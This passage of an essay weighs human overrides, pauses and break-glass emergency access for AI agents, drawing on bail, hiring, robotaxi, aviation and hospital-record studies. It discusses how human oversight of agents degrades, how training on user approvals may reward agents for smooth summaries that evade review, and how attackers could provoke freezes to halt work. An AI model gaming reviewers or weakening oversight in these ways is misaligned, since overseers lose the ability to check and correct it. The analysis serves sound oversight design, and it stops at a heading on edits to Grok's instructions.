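Suppose a theft would drain $10,000 a minute and has a 10 percent chance of happening this year. If keyholders need 30 minutes to stop it, the loss would be $300,000, and if a committee needs 75 minutes, the loss would be $750,000. The committee's extra 45 minutes therefore cost $45,000 a year on average. The committee is the better choice if customers' greater trust in it is worth more than that, assuming both groups would cause the same disruption.

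The formula treats disruption as a single shock, however long a pause lasts. Elem and Talmon argue that if duration counted, a three-day vote would look 144 times as destructive as a 30-minute decision. Ignoring duration is reasonable for the time spent deciding whether to pause, but much less so for the pause itself. A shop that switches off its agent for three days lets down many more customers than one that does so for half an hour. The length of a pause matters here because separating the power to stop from the power to restart tends to make pauses longer. Under Compound's second version, a guardian who pauses new loans by mistake cannot undo it, and borrowers must wait about a week for the token holders to do so.

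Deadlock is a related danger. Changing Ghoroghi's protected rules requires the consent of every class of party, so any one class can block a change that everyone else wants. Ruan and Zhang partly avoid deadlock by planning for missed responses. When a human reviewer misses a deadline, the task goes to a backup group, and if that group doesn't respond either, the task fails. Silence therefore doesn't count as approval, but people can cancel a task by ignoring it.

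A power that expires may be gone when someone needs it. Balancer, a trading service, let its developers pause certain pools of money only for a fixed period after launch, so that customers would eventually not have to trust the developers. When thieves attacked in November 2025, the period had ended for some older pools and nobody could pause them. Newer pools were still within the period, and pausing them contained the loss. Ackerman's proposal for emergencies that lapse unless legislators renew them avoids this problem, because it ends a particular use of the power without removing the ability to use it again.

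Stops can also do harm directly. When the operators of BNB Chain halted the entire network in October 2022 to contain a $570 million theft, they suspended the transactions of people who had nothing to do with it. Attackers can also exploit a stop that is easy to trigger. In AgentCity, three freezes within 20 minutes can halt a whole mission, so an adversary who provokes three odd-looking but harmless events can shut down other people's work.

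Ruan and Zhang recognize this danger and propose letting the panel discount false alarms and requiring more freezes before an agent with a good reputation is shut down. After each shutdown, they would also double the period over which the system counts freezes, from 20 minutes to 40 and then 80. That seems counterproductive, because a longer period gives the attacker more time to provoke the next three freezes.

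Sometimes a system has no safe way to stop. The building Ghoroghi describes falls back on its normal schedule whenever the verifier refuses a command, which works as long as that schedule is safe. But in a heatwave, with a limit on the power supply and a fault in the cooling plant, every command might break a protected rule, including the command to carry on as before. Ghoroghi leaves open what the system should do then.

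## Do people who override do better than the rule they set aside?

When every command in an overheated building would break a protected rule, somebody has to choose which rule to break. People who think human overseers should be free to override rules expect them to do better than the rule when they override it, while people who want the same rules for everyone doubt this. Anyone who would allow single exceptions but no rule changes also has to believe that the exceptions do more good than harm.

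### What an override has to beat

Suppose an override is right with probability *q*. A right override gains *g* compared with following the rule, and a wrong one loses *l*. Overriding then pays on average only if

*qg* > (1 − *q*)*l*

which is the same as saying that *q* must be greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*).

The customer who claims $2,000 needs a hotel room on Saturday night. If the claim is honest, the shop will pay it on Monday anyway, so paying now only gives the customer somewhere to sleep, which the managers might value at $400. If the claim is fraudulent, the shop loses $2,000. The supervisor therefore has to be right more than five times in six for overrides to do more good than harm. If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, an override gains $240 and loses $800 on average, for a net loss of $560.

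But the room costs only $300, and the other $1,700 can wait. If the shop caps weekend exceptions at $300, the gain is still $400 but the loss falls to $300, so the supervisor has to be right only 43 percent of the time to break even. With the same accuracy as before, the supervisor now gains the shop an average of $120 per override.

A cap works this well only when the first few dollars bring most of the benefit. If it reduces the gain and the loss in the same proportion, the required *q* doesn't change, and a supervisor who overrides badly still does harm, though less. A cap of $100 would be useless here because it wouldn't pay for a room.

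The value of *q* depends on the agent as well as the supervisor. Suppose the agent gets 200 of 1,000 cases wrong. The supervisor corrects 80 percent of those mistakes but also wrongly overrides 5 percent of the good decisions. That makes 160 correct overrides and 40 wrong ones, so *q* is 80 percent. If a better model gets only 20 of the 1,000 cases wrong, the same supervisor makes 16 correct overrides and 49 wrong ones, and *q* drops to about 25 percent.

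That is a reason to be careful with the most detailed studies of overriding, published between 2015 and 2023. They all concern statistical scores and forecasts and predate today's agents. Their participants also overrode a recommendation, whereas a supervisor who pays $2,000 overrides a limit. The formula also assumes that the overseer is trying to get the decision right, which a dishonest one is not.

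### Taking over from today's systems

Self-driving cars provide some of the few public records of people overriding current AI. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes a case from Austin, Texas, in January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

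In this case the software had applied the rule correctly until a person told it the rule didn't apply. But the software was not very reliable. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had recalled its cars the month before, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year.

Tesla's robotaxis have crashed at least three times while a remote operator was driving, according to Electrek (2026). Each time, the operator had taken over because the software was stuck. In July 2025 an operator drove up a curb and into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour, and in January 2026 another operator hit a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. The OECD's *Tesla Robotaxi Test Rides Require Human Intervention After AI Driving Errors* (2025) also records staff stepping in to correct the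 software's errors, such as driving the wrong way down a one-way street.

Tesla doesn't disclose how often remote operators take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate their crash rate. Even if the rate were known, it would be hard to compare with the software's, because operators take over only after the software has failed, often in a difficult spot.

Experiments with current language models avoid some of these problems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people answered questions with a model's help, in subjects where they were unlikely to know anything the model did not. Some participants consulted a model as they liked, while others also saw opposing arguments or got a model's guidance on what to research. Neither kind of extra help improved results overall. In a 2022 experiment, people consulting a model had done better than either people or the model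 alone.

The difference fits the arithmetic above, since a more accurate model leaves fewer mistakes for a person to find. These studies deserve more weight than the older ones because their models are closer to those inside today's agents. But the participants lacked the advantage of private information, which a supervisor could get by, for example, calling a customer's bank.

### Exceptions in court and in hiring

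*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges, who decide whether to release defendants before trial, in a large mid-Atlantic American city. The law there lets judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. An algorithm scores that risk and recommends release or detention. The sample covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18 percent of cases, rejecting 12 percent of its recommendations to release and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain.

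Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants. Comparing results directly would be misleading, because a lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one, and a defendant in jail cannot miss court. They therefore had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so the defendants of judges who released nearly everyone below a given score gave a good indication of how that whole group would behave.

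About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than choosing at random. On average, overriding raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Because the comparison holds the release rate fixed, each override in effect swaps one defendant for another. A right swap prevents one case of misconduct and a wrong swap adds one, so *g* and *l* are equal and *q* has to exceed one half, which it did not for most judges.

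The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify this group reliably, which makes it hard to let only them override. They resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience, and overrode the algorithm about as often, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls the evidence about this group suggestive, since the study had only 62 judges.

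Hiring managers show a similar pattern. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) used data from 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green (most promising), yellow or red (least promising), and managers could ignore it. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people. On average, they made 22 percent of the exceptions they could have made.

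Hoffman and colleagues measured success by how long people stayed, which matters in a business where the median worker leaves after 99 days. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who left about 6 percent sooner. If managers had overridden the test only when they knew something useful, more exceptions should have led to better hires. In the firms that recorded output, the researchers also found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers.

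The test lengthened employment much less where managers often ignored it. The gain was about 26 percent at locations with an average exception rate, but only about 9 percent at locations where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

This was not an experiment, and Hoffman and colleagues could see who started work but not who got an offer. A manager whose green applicants all declined would therefore wrongly appear to have overruled the test. Averaging over many groups of applicants reduces this problem. In a more direct comparison, green applicants who lost out to a red one but were later hired by the same manager stayed roughly 14 percent longer than the red applicant. For green applicants who had lost out to a yellow one, the difference was 4 percent and too uncertain to mean much.

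Supporters of discretion might reply that these people were not held accountable enough. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, the judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little throughout. This shows that fear of being held accountable can change decisions without improving them. However, voters are crude reviewers, and someone who reads the file without knowing the outcome might do better.

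### What the better overriders knew

The judges who beat the algorithm seem to have known which extra facts mattered. In a survey, they gave more importance than their colleagues to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated cases. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offense, they detained more low-risk defendants, which did not detectably reduce misconduct.

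Workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also had access to useful facts when they decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. The county discovered that a technical fault had fed the tool wrong data, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. To test whether workers had noticed the wrong scores, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, examined a sample of 11,802 reports from before and after the county introduced the tool.

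Workers often recognized when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. The investigations tended to support their decisions. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, but for only 15 percent of the rest.

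Workers were worse at overriding scores that were too high. The tool marked the riskiest reports for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. When the tool marked a report by mistake, they still investigated it 57 percent of the time. This may be partly sensible, because if missing a child in danger is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, a worker who investigates despite a low score needs to be right only about 9 percent of the time.

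De-Arteaga and colleagues mostly took the right answer to be the score the tool would have given with correct data. Their study is therefore good evidence that people can catch a broken algorithm, but weak evidence that people can do better than a working one. De-Arteaga and colleagues attributed the workers' success partly to being able to hear the call and consult the original records, and to having learned the job before the tool arrived. They left open whether people who started afterwards would do as well.

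Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, expect that people who override would not do better than the rule. They apply to agents an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. Someone who approves an agent's actions all day gets little chance to look for evidence or work through a problem alone. The agent produces plans and results faster than anyone can read them, so people start to trust a plan because it reads well, or code because it passes its tests. Newcomers may never learn the job well enough to take it over. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", and they think the damage is worst for rare events, which nobody gets to practice handling during routine work.

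They also describe how the problem could make itself worse. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train the agent on it. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favor smooth summaries that make careful review harder.

This position paper reports no new experiment. It relies on earlier automation research, programmers' accounts of their own boredom, and early findings such as weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. None of this evidence measures how *q* changes as an overseer spends months with an agent. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The first point is good, and the second may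 well be true but is so far a prediction.

The proposed remedies include regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, and deliberate errors planted in the agent's output to check whether anyone notices. The shop could use planted errors to estimate a supervisor's *q*. It would also have to plant some correct decisions that look strange, because a supervisor who rejected everything would catch every error.

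### A little room to adjust

An organization can limit how far each override goes, even if most people override badly and nobody can reliably pick out the exceptions. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested such limits in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Participants predicted high school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test and could use a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

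In the first experiment, with 288 people in a laboratory, 32 percent chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, and 76 percent did when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a second experiment, with 816 people online, the size of the allowed adjustment hardly mattered. About 71 percent chose the model when they could move its forecasts by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68 percent did when the limit was 2.

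The third experiment, with 818 people, compared capped and uncapped adjustments. After a first round of forecasts and feedback on their errors, participants chose a method for a second round:

| Method in the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 |
| Model, with unlimited adjustments | 20.25 |
| Model alone | 18.20 |
| Model, with adjustments of up to 10 | 17.90 |

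The small advantage of capped adjustments over the model alone could easily be chance. The evidence that they beat unlimited adjustments is much stronger. People who chose different methods may have differed in skill, but Dietvorst and colleagues randomly offered people either capped or unlimited adjustments, and the groups offered capped ones also made smaller errors.

The cap therefore seems to have made people's adjustments harmless but not helpful. It is still useful, because people who aren't allowed to change a system's output at all often stop using it. But the participants were volunteers who could win at most a dollar in the two online experiments, and they had no information about the students that the model lacked. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that a tight cap may do harm when people have important information that the algorithm lacks.

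Tesla has a cap of this kind for its remote drivers. Brajeshwar reports in *Tesla Robotaxis involved in two low-speed crashes while under remote teleoperator control* that the company told lawmakers it allows remote driving only below 10 miles per hour. Operators still hit a fence and a barricade, but the cap kept both crashes slow. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that neither car had passengers.

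Hoffman and colleagues also mention the possibility of capping how many exceptions a manager may make. This affects *q* instead of *l*. A supervisor who can make only a few exceptions a month has a reason to save them for the clearest cases, though a deserving customer may still turn up after the supervisor has used the last one.

### The last fifty feet above the Hudson

A cap can also apply at the worst moment. In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet after taking off from New York's LaGuardia Airport, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The captain landed the plane, an Airbus A320, on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and everyone aboard survived.

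The A320's flight-control software prevents a pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings stall, or lose lift. Near that limit, the software may also weaken the pilot's commands. In the last 50 feet of the descent, the captain pulled the control stick all the way back to raise the nose and soften the landing. The NTSB's accident report found that the software weakened this input. The wings met the air at an angle of between 13 and 14 degrees, below the maximum of 17.5 for the plane's weight and configuration. The FAA's summary of the accident, *Airbus SAS A320-214*, also states that the protection inhibited the captain's attempt to raise the nose.

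The captain thought he was flying at a safe speed, but the flight recorder showed that during the last 200 feet the plane was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that gives a proper margin against a stall. The NTSB partly blamed stress and workload. Alarms about the approaching ground had also probably suppressed the low-speed warning. A pilot who doesn't know how slowly he is flying is badly placed to judge how much further he can raise the nose, so the case for letting him override the software is weaker than it looks.

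The software's stall protection let the captain pull fully back without risking a stall. Without it, he might have used the extra 3.5 degrees to land more gently, or he might have stalled just above the water. The investigators recommended teaching pilots that the software may weaken their inputs, which Airbus's training had left out. They did not recommend removing the limit.

The captain's judgment was much better on questions that the software did not decide. In the one simulation that allowed a realistic 35 seconds to understand the problem and choose, the pilots tried to return to LaGuardia and failed. The NTSB concluded that the river had offered the best chance of survival. The captain also started the auxiliary power unit, a small onboard generator, long before its turn in the emergency checklist. The checklist did not fit his situation, because Airbus had written it for engine failures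 above 20,000 feet and the crew had time for only about a third of it. Starting the generator early kept the electrical power on, and with it the stall protection, a hard limit that he turned out to need.

One flight can't show how often people are right in such emergencies, and neither can the other studies, because they average over ordinary cases. A reviewer needs roughly 200 overrides to tell a supervisor who is right 60 percent of the time from one who is guessing. The bail judges made only about 110 each in three and a half years, which helps explain why the good ones were hard to identify. For an emergency that happens once a year, collecting 200 overrides would take two centuries. Pooling overrides from many overseers would be faster but would hide the differences between them.

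The stakes are also different in emergencies. If a right override gains a hundred times what a wrong one loses, overriding is worthwhile even with a 1 percent chance of being right. That is probably why the emergency rules for pilots and nuclear operators make sense without proof that people usually judge well. But if a wrong override would cause the catastrophe and the ratio is reversed, the chance of being right must be about 99 percent. A frightened person with a minute to decide may not know which kind of emergency it is.

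Drills can provide some of the missing evidence. After the accident, pilots in a simulator tried 12 times to land on water within the limits Airbus had set for keeping the fuselage mostly intact, and succeeded once. They knew that the engines would fail and that nobody would die, so pilots in a real emergency would probably do worse.

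## Does emergency access stay exceptional?

A real emergency can justify an override that is probably wrong because the stakes are high, but ordinary work can't. How often people use an emergency power therefore matters as much as how well they judge. Hospitals have some of the best records of how often such powers are used. Doctors and nurses sometimes need the file of a patient who isn't theirs, and many hospitals let them open it if they say they need it.

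### How break-glass access works

*Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* (Stark, Gewald and colleagues, 2018) explains that the name "break the glass" comes from the pane that people break to pull a fire alarm. *Access a patient record in an emergency (Break the glass access)*, a help page from the online health records supplier Patients Know Best, describes a simple version. A clinician without access to a record selects an option stating that they need it for the patient's safety. A message warns that this access is only for emergencies and that the system will log it. The access lasts until the clinician next logs out. Registered patients are notified by email, and the privacy officer at the clinician's organization gets a report of every such access by its staff.

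The shop's $2,000 button could work in much the same way:

1. The supervisor claims emergency access, and nobody has to approve it.
2. The supervisor states a reason before any money moves.
3. The payment tool lifts the limit for this customer only.
4. The tool alerts the manager on call.
5. The tool records who did what, when and why, in a log that the supervisor cannot edit.
6. The permission lapses after, say, 30 minutes.
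7. Somebody else reviews the payment on the next working day.

This is the free hand with a later reckoning, built into software, and it leaves the standing rules alone.

Dean Povey, a computer security researcher in Brisbane, developed a theory of the idea in 1999 and called it "optimistic security". Ordinary access control is pessimistic, since it refuses whatever an administrator has not allowed in advance. *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (Povey, 1999) describes an office worker who comes in early to print an urgent proposal and finds the printer's settings wrong and no administrator around. An optimistic system lets the worker change the settings instead of waiting for the administrator, who can review the change later and undo it if necessary. The system still blocks actions that the administrator has marked as dangerous.

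Under Povey's rules, every action of this kind must have a second procedure that reverses it. The system must write both to a log that users can add to but not alter. Only an administrator may decide who can use which procedures, so the worker can fix the printer but cannot give anyone else permission.

The scheme assumes that users generally behave well, that they rarely need to go beyond their permissions, and that an administrator can repair any damage. Povey thought it a poor fit for accounting systems because of fraud, but suggested it for health care. The assumption about repair is weak there, because a hospital can restore an altered file but can't undo a breach of privacy, such as a nurse reading a neighbor's diagnosis.

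The security rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals and insurers to have a procedure for getting necessary electronic records in an emergency, but the procedure doesn't have to follow this design. The rule also requires them to log activity in their systems and review the logs regularly.

The main American catalog of security controls, SP 800-53 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), comes closer to the full mechanism. One control allows an "audited override" of access limits, and each organization chooses the conditions and eligible roles. Another requires dual authorization for selected commands, though NIST tells organizations to consider the risks of this where public safety needs an immediate response. A third is separation of duties, and NIST recommends that the people who administer access not also administer the audit. NIST includes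 separation of duties in its baselines for moderate- and high-impact systems but leaves the other two optional.

Guidance for AI agents has so far adopted part of this idea. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* advises companies to write and rehearse instructions for people to take over when an agent fails. The instructions should cover which credentials people need, whom to call, and when to hand the work back. AWS also recommends fixed triggers, such as an error rate above 50 percent for 15 minutes, so that operators don't have to debate whether a failure is serious enough to take over. It recommends discussing the procedure every quarter and running a full drill twice a year.

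A fixed trigger limits emergency access more firmly than a clinician's own word does. But the advice doesn't include recording or reviewing what people do with the emergency credentials, so an operator who takes over for a good reason can then do anything the credentials allow.

Neither HIPAA nor NIST sets a number above which emergency access has stopped being exceptional.

### Two buttons in Norway

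Norwegian hospitals have two ways around their access rules: one for emergencies, and a general exception for staff with a legitimate need that the rule-makers didn't foresee. These staff pick a reason from a list or type their own, and the record opens.

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of one record system and concluded that staff used exceptions too often and too widely for them to be called exceptional. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, reported that exceptions involved about half of 100,000 patient records and about 45 percent of users. Haigh, Payne and Epstein (2007), in *Review of the ACSAC, the Annual Security Applications Conference*, covered the conference where Rostad and Edsberg presented the study and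 noted that about 25 percent of accesses were exceptions, concentrated in certain wards. The figures for records and accesses can both be right, because staff may have opened half of the records through an exception at least once and still used the ordinary route for three accesses in four.

A later count, which separated the two buttons, makes emergency access look more exceptional than these figures do. In *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, Hystad (2014) reports the count from Rostad's doctoral research. In one month at eight hospitals, staff used the general exception 54,096 times and the emergency button 67 times, or about once for every 800 general exceptions.

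Hystad found the same pattern at a hospital trust in southern Norway. In August and September 2013, its staff made 33,577 exceptions, 180 of them for emergencies. The largest category was internal checks and quality assurance, with 10,031. Most of the rest were for requests from a patient's clinician, finishing earlier work, and supplying documents to authorities and insurers. The 588 secretaries averaged about 20 exceptions each, or roughly 11,700 altogether, just over a third of the total. Senior doctors averaged fewer than eight. Most of the exceptions were for office work that nobody had allowed for when setting up the access rules.

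Use of the emergency button stayed rare. It was more trouble, since staff had to explain themselves in their own words, and Norway's code of conduct for health data treats each use as a deviation that the hospital must follow up. But the button beside it also usually gave them what they needed. I suspect this mattered more, though the counts can't separate the two explanations. If the shop gave its supervisors only an emergency button, they would use it for stranded customers, but also for faulty heaters, misprinted prices and anything else the $500 limit doesn't fit.

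Better rules ought to reduce the need for exceptions. Rostad's thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), recommends fitting access to the way care works in practice. The trust Hystad studied moved in that direction in October 2012, when it began to tie access to a decision to treat the patient instead of to job and ward alone. About ten months later, its staff were still making more than 16,000 exceptions a month. They told Hystad that they had to authorize themselves too often, with too many keystrokes, and that the list of reasons often lacked the real one. Exceptions were clearly still common after the change, though the count doesn't show whether the change helped.

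### A warning screen in Porto

A hospital in Porto came closer to running a before-and-after test. Portuguese law allows only a defined group of specialists to see reports containing genetic information. Until April 2009, other staff could open them anyway. From May 2009, anyone outside the group saw a warning about the law and the possible consequences, and had to give a reason before continuing.

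Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, counted 5,608 attempts to open reports by people outside the group of authorized specialists through the end of 2012. These people gave up after the warning in 2,537 attempts, or 45 percent, and went ahead in the other 3,071. The specialists opened reports only 567 times over the same period, so more than five in six openings were exceptions.

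The warning seems to have helped. Outsiders opened about 47 reports a month before it and about 70 a month afterwards, but the number of stored reports had grown from 2,875 to 7,774, so the rate per stored report fell. The 45 percent figure probably overstates the warning's effect, though. Nearly everyone who gave up closed the window, and Ferreira and colleagues wonder whether some mistook the warning for an error and started again. One frequent user went ahead 131 times and gave up 128 times, which looks more like trouble with the pop-up than second thoughts.

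That user gave the same reason all 131 times: they belonged, or should belong, to the authorized group. The hospital should have either added the user to the group or, if the claim was wrong, told them to stop. It seems to have done neither, because the three heaviest users of 2009 and 2010 were still outside the group and still overriding in 2011 and 2012. Of the people who typed their own reason, about half wrote that they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. A rule that makes doctors break the glass to read results they asked for will produce exceptions for as long as it lasts. Repeated exceptions clearly turned into a rule here without anyone deciding that they should.

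### The medicine cabinet at Vanderbilt

Many hospital wards keep drugs in a computerized cabinet. Usually, a nurse can take out a drug only after a pharmacist has checked the order, but an override opens the drawer without that check for patients who can't wait. The cabinets can make treatment safer. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* (Jung, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) reviews 54 publications about them, including a French study in which dose errors fell by 79 percent after a geriatric ward introduced a cabinet along with daily single-dose packs.

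The same review cites a 2023 article warning that nurses often use the override when there is no emergency, and that this contributes to medication errors. That article is a safety reminder for nurses, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. Jung and colleagues also cite a 2019 article warning that staff may come to trust the cabinet too much.

A death at Vanderbilt University Medical Center shows how the habit can do harm. In December 2017, a nurse went to a cabinet for Versed, a sedative, to calm a 75-year-old patient before a scan. She typed "VE", but the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. She then used the override, searched again and took out vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles, including those used for breathing. The patient died the next day. A pharmacist had already approved the order for Versed, so the right drug was available without an override.

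The nurse admitted her mistake. She also testified that nurses at the hospital were overriding the cabinets every day because technical problems were delaying ordinary access. She said this patient's care alone had involved at least 20 overrides in three days. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult.

The override was one of several failures, since the nurse also missed a warning on the vial's cap. But if staff click through an override 20 times in three days for one patient, an override is no longer a sign of anything unusual. By her account, the hospital's software had made the exception routine, and punishing her did not change that.

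The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American charity, later recommended that cabinets require at least five letters in any search made through an override. This makes mistakes during overrides less likely but doesn't make overrides rarer. Reducing mistakes may be the more realistic aim on a ward where patients often can't wait.

### Who reads the log

Review is supposed to keep people honest, but it takes staff time. If checking each of the month's 54,096 general exceptions took two minutes, the whole set would take about 1,800 hours, or a month of full-time work for eleven people. Reviewing the 67 emergencies would take one person less than a week, even at half an hour each.

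The evidence from Norway fits this arithmetic. Rostad and Edsberg judged that auditing their log for misuse was not feasible, because it was so large and staff often gave stock phrases or uninformative reasons. Magnussen and Stavik simulated the work for a master's thesis and found that checking even a few percent of the entries would be a very large job at a big hospital. Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national audit office, examined four hospital trusts and found no systematic follow-up of what staff had opened. At two of them, staff had borrowed each other's logins, so those entries were logged under the wrong person's name.

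Software can narrow down which accesses need review. Stark and colleagues sorted more than 60,000 accesses at a large university hospital into plausible and questionable ones, so that its data protection officer could examine the questionable ones instead of a random sample. Hystad describes a pilot in Oslo that scored 7.3 million record openings for unusual patterns. About 150 scored especially high, and the hospital passed 29 of them to managers. But in Norwegian surveys, 13.6 to 17.6 percent of staff admitted reading confidential records without a professional reason, so the software probably missed many such cases.

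Promptly telling employees that their unauthorized access was noticed may work better than investigating them later. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial at a large American academic medical center. Between January and July 2018, the center's monitoring system flagged 444 employees who had opened, without permission, the records of patients they were not treating. The hospital chose 219 of them at random and emailed them on the night of the access to say that they had opened a record without a known work-related purpose and that unauthorized access violates privacy. It did not contact the other 225 until the trial ended.

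| | Emailed that night | Not emailed |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Did it again by the end of July | 4 (2 percent) | 90 (40 percent) |
| Average unauthorized accesses per person | 1.02 | 2.45 |

This is a very large effect for one email, and random selection makes differences between the groups an unlikely explanation, although Jiang and colleagues oddly call their trial nonrandomized. The paper's methods section also describes a statistical test of hospitals' Medicaid costs, which evidently belongs to a different study. One of the three authors worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records.

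The trial took place at one hospital and concerned snooping, not emergency access. Of the 326 repeat offenses in the group that got no email, 313 involved the same patient. The email therefore mostly stopped people from going back to a record they had already opened, and the trial couldn't show whether it would discourage anyone from opening a first one. The trial also compared a prompt warning with no warning, so it doesn't show that an email works better than a phone call from a manager.

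The method is harder to apply to break-glass access. The hospital's software could identify offenders because they had no role in the patient's care and no permission, but everyone who breaks the glass lacks ordinary permission, including a doctor who has just saved a life. An automatic email that implied wrongdoing would insult the people the system exists to help. A neutral message might work, such as "You paid $2,000 above the limit tonight, and Monday's reviewer will read your reason." It would remind an honest supervisor that someone is watching, though it would probably do little to prevent deliberate sabotage.

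### When declaring an emergency is easy

Constitutions raise the same problem on a larger scale, and about nine in ten contain emergency provisions. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared countries and found that basic human rights suffer more where the constitution makes it easier to declare an emergency. They also found that natural disasters of similar severity kill more people where an emergency gives the executive more additional power.

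They had not expected the second result, because a government with more emergency powers should be able to save more lives in a flood. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power. Comparisons between countries can't prove this, because countries with weak institutions may write generous emergency clauses and also handle floods badly, without one causing the other.

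If Bjørnskov and Voigt are right, though, the designer of an emergency power has to consider what it lets someone do as well as how hard it is to invoke. A supervisor gains little by inventing an emergency if the access opens only one customer's refund. If the same access opened the whole payment system, including the settings page, an impatient supervisor would always have a reason to claim an emergency.

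### What keeps the number down

The best-supported safeguard is an ordinary way to handle ordinary gaps in the rules. In Norway, staff who had one seldom used the emergency button, and at Vanderbilt, according to the nurse, overrides became routine when the ordinary route stopped working properly. However, Norway's general exception was so easy to use that it became a second problem, so a shop that moves its awkward refunds to an easier button still has to review them.

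Warnings help if people don't see them all the time. The American Medical Association (AMA) advises health systems to stop putting break-the-glass prompts on all employees' patient records, and to keep them for those who have asked for the protection. Its stated reason is efficiency, but fewer prompts should also make each one harder to ignore.

Making people state a reason is a weaker safeguard than it appears. Among the staff who used the general exception most at one Oslo hospital, a third did not consciously choose a reason from the list, according to Hystad. In Porto, a reason that someone had already given a hundred times worked as well as a new one. Reasons are more useful for fixing the rules. The informative ones gave Rostad and Edsberg starting points for working out which needs the ordinary access rules should cover, and a shop could use its supervisors' reasons the same way.

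None of these studies shows that expiry makes exceptions less frequent, and it may not limit how long each one lasts if users can choose the expiry date. In the system that Hystad studied, self-authorized access ended after one day by default, but users could set the number of days themselves. At the shop, the same setting would let a supervisor claim emergency access on Saturday and keep it long after the emergency ended.

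Logging can discourage people from reading records even when nobody checks the log, including people who need the information for their work. In one Norwegian survey that Hystad cites, 5.1 percent of respondents had at least once not read information they should have read, because the system would record that they had. In another, 14.7 percent agreed at least partly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading something they needed professionally. A low count of emergency accesses may therefore mean that a shop has excellent rules, or that its supervisors leave customers without a hotel to avoid having to explain themselves later.

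## What insiders have done with control interfaces

Fear of being logged can deter honest staff from necessary work, but it does little to stop someone who believes a change will help, and even less to stop someone who has just lost their job. The last two kinds of people appear in the best-known cases of trouble with control interfaces. Most of these cases don't involve AI agents, but they are useful because the people in them, like overseers of agents, had accounts that could do things ordinary users could not.

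### Two edits to Grok's instructions

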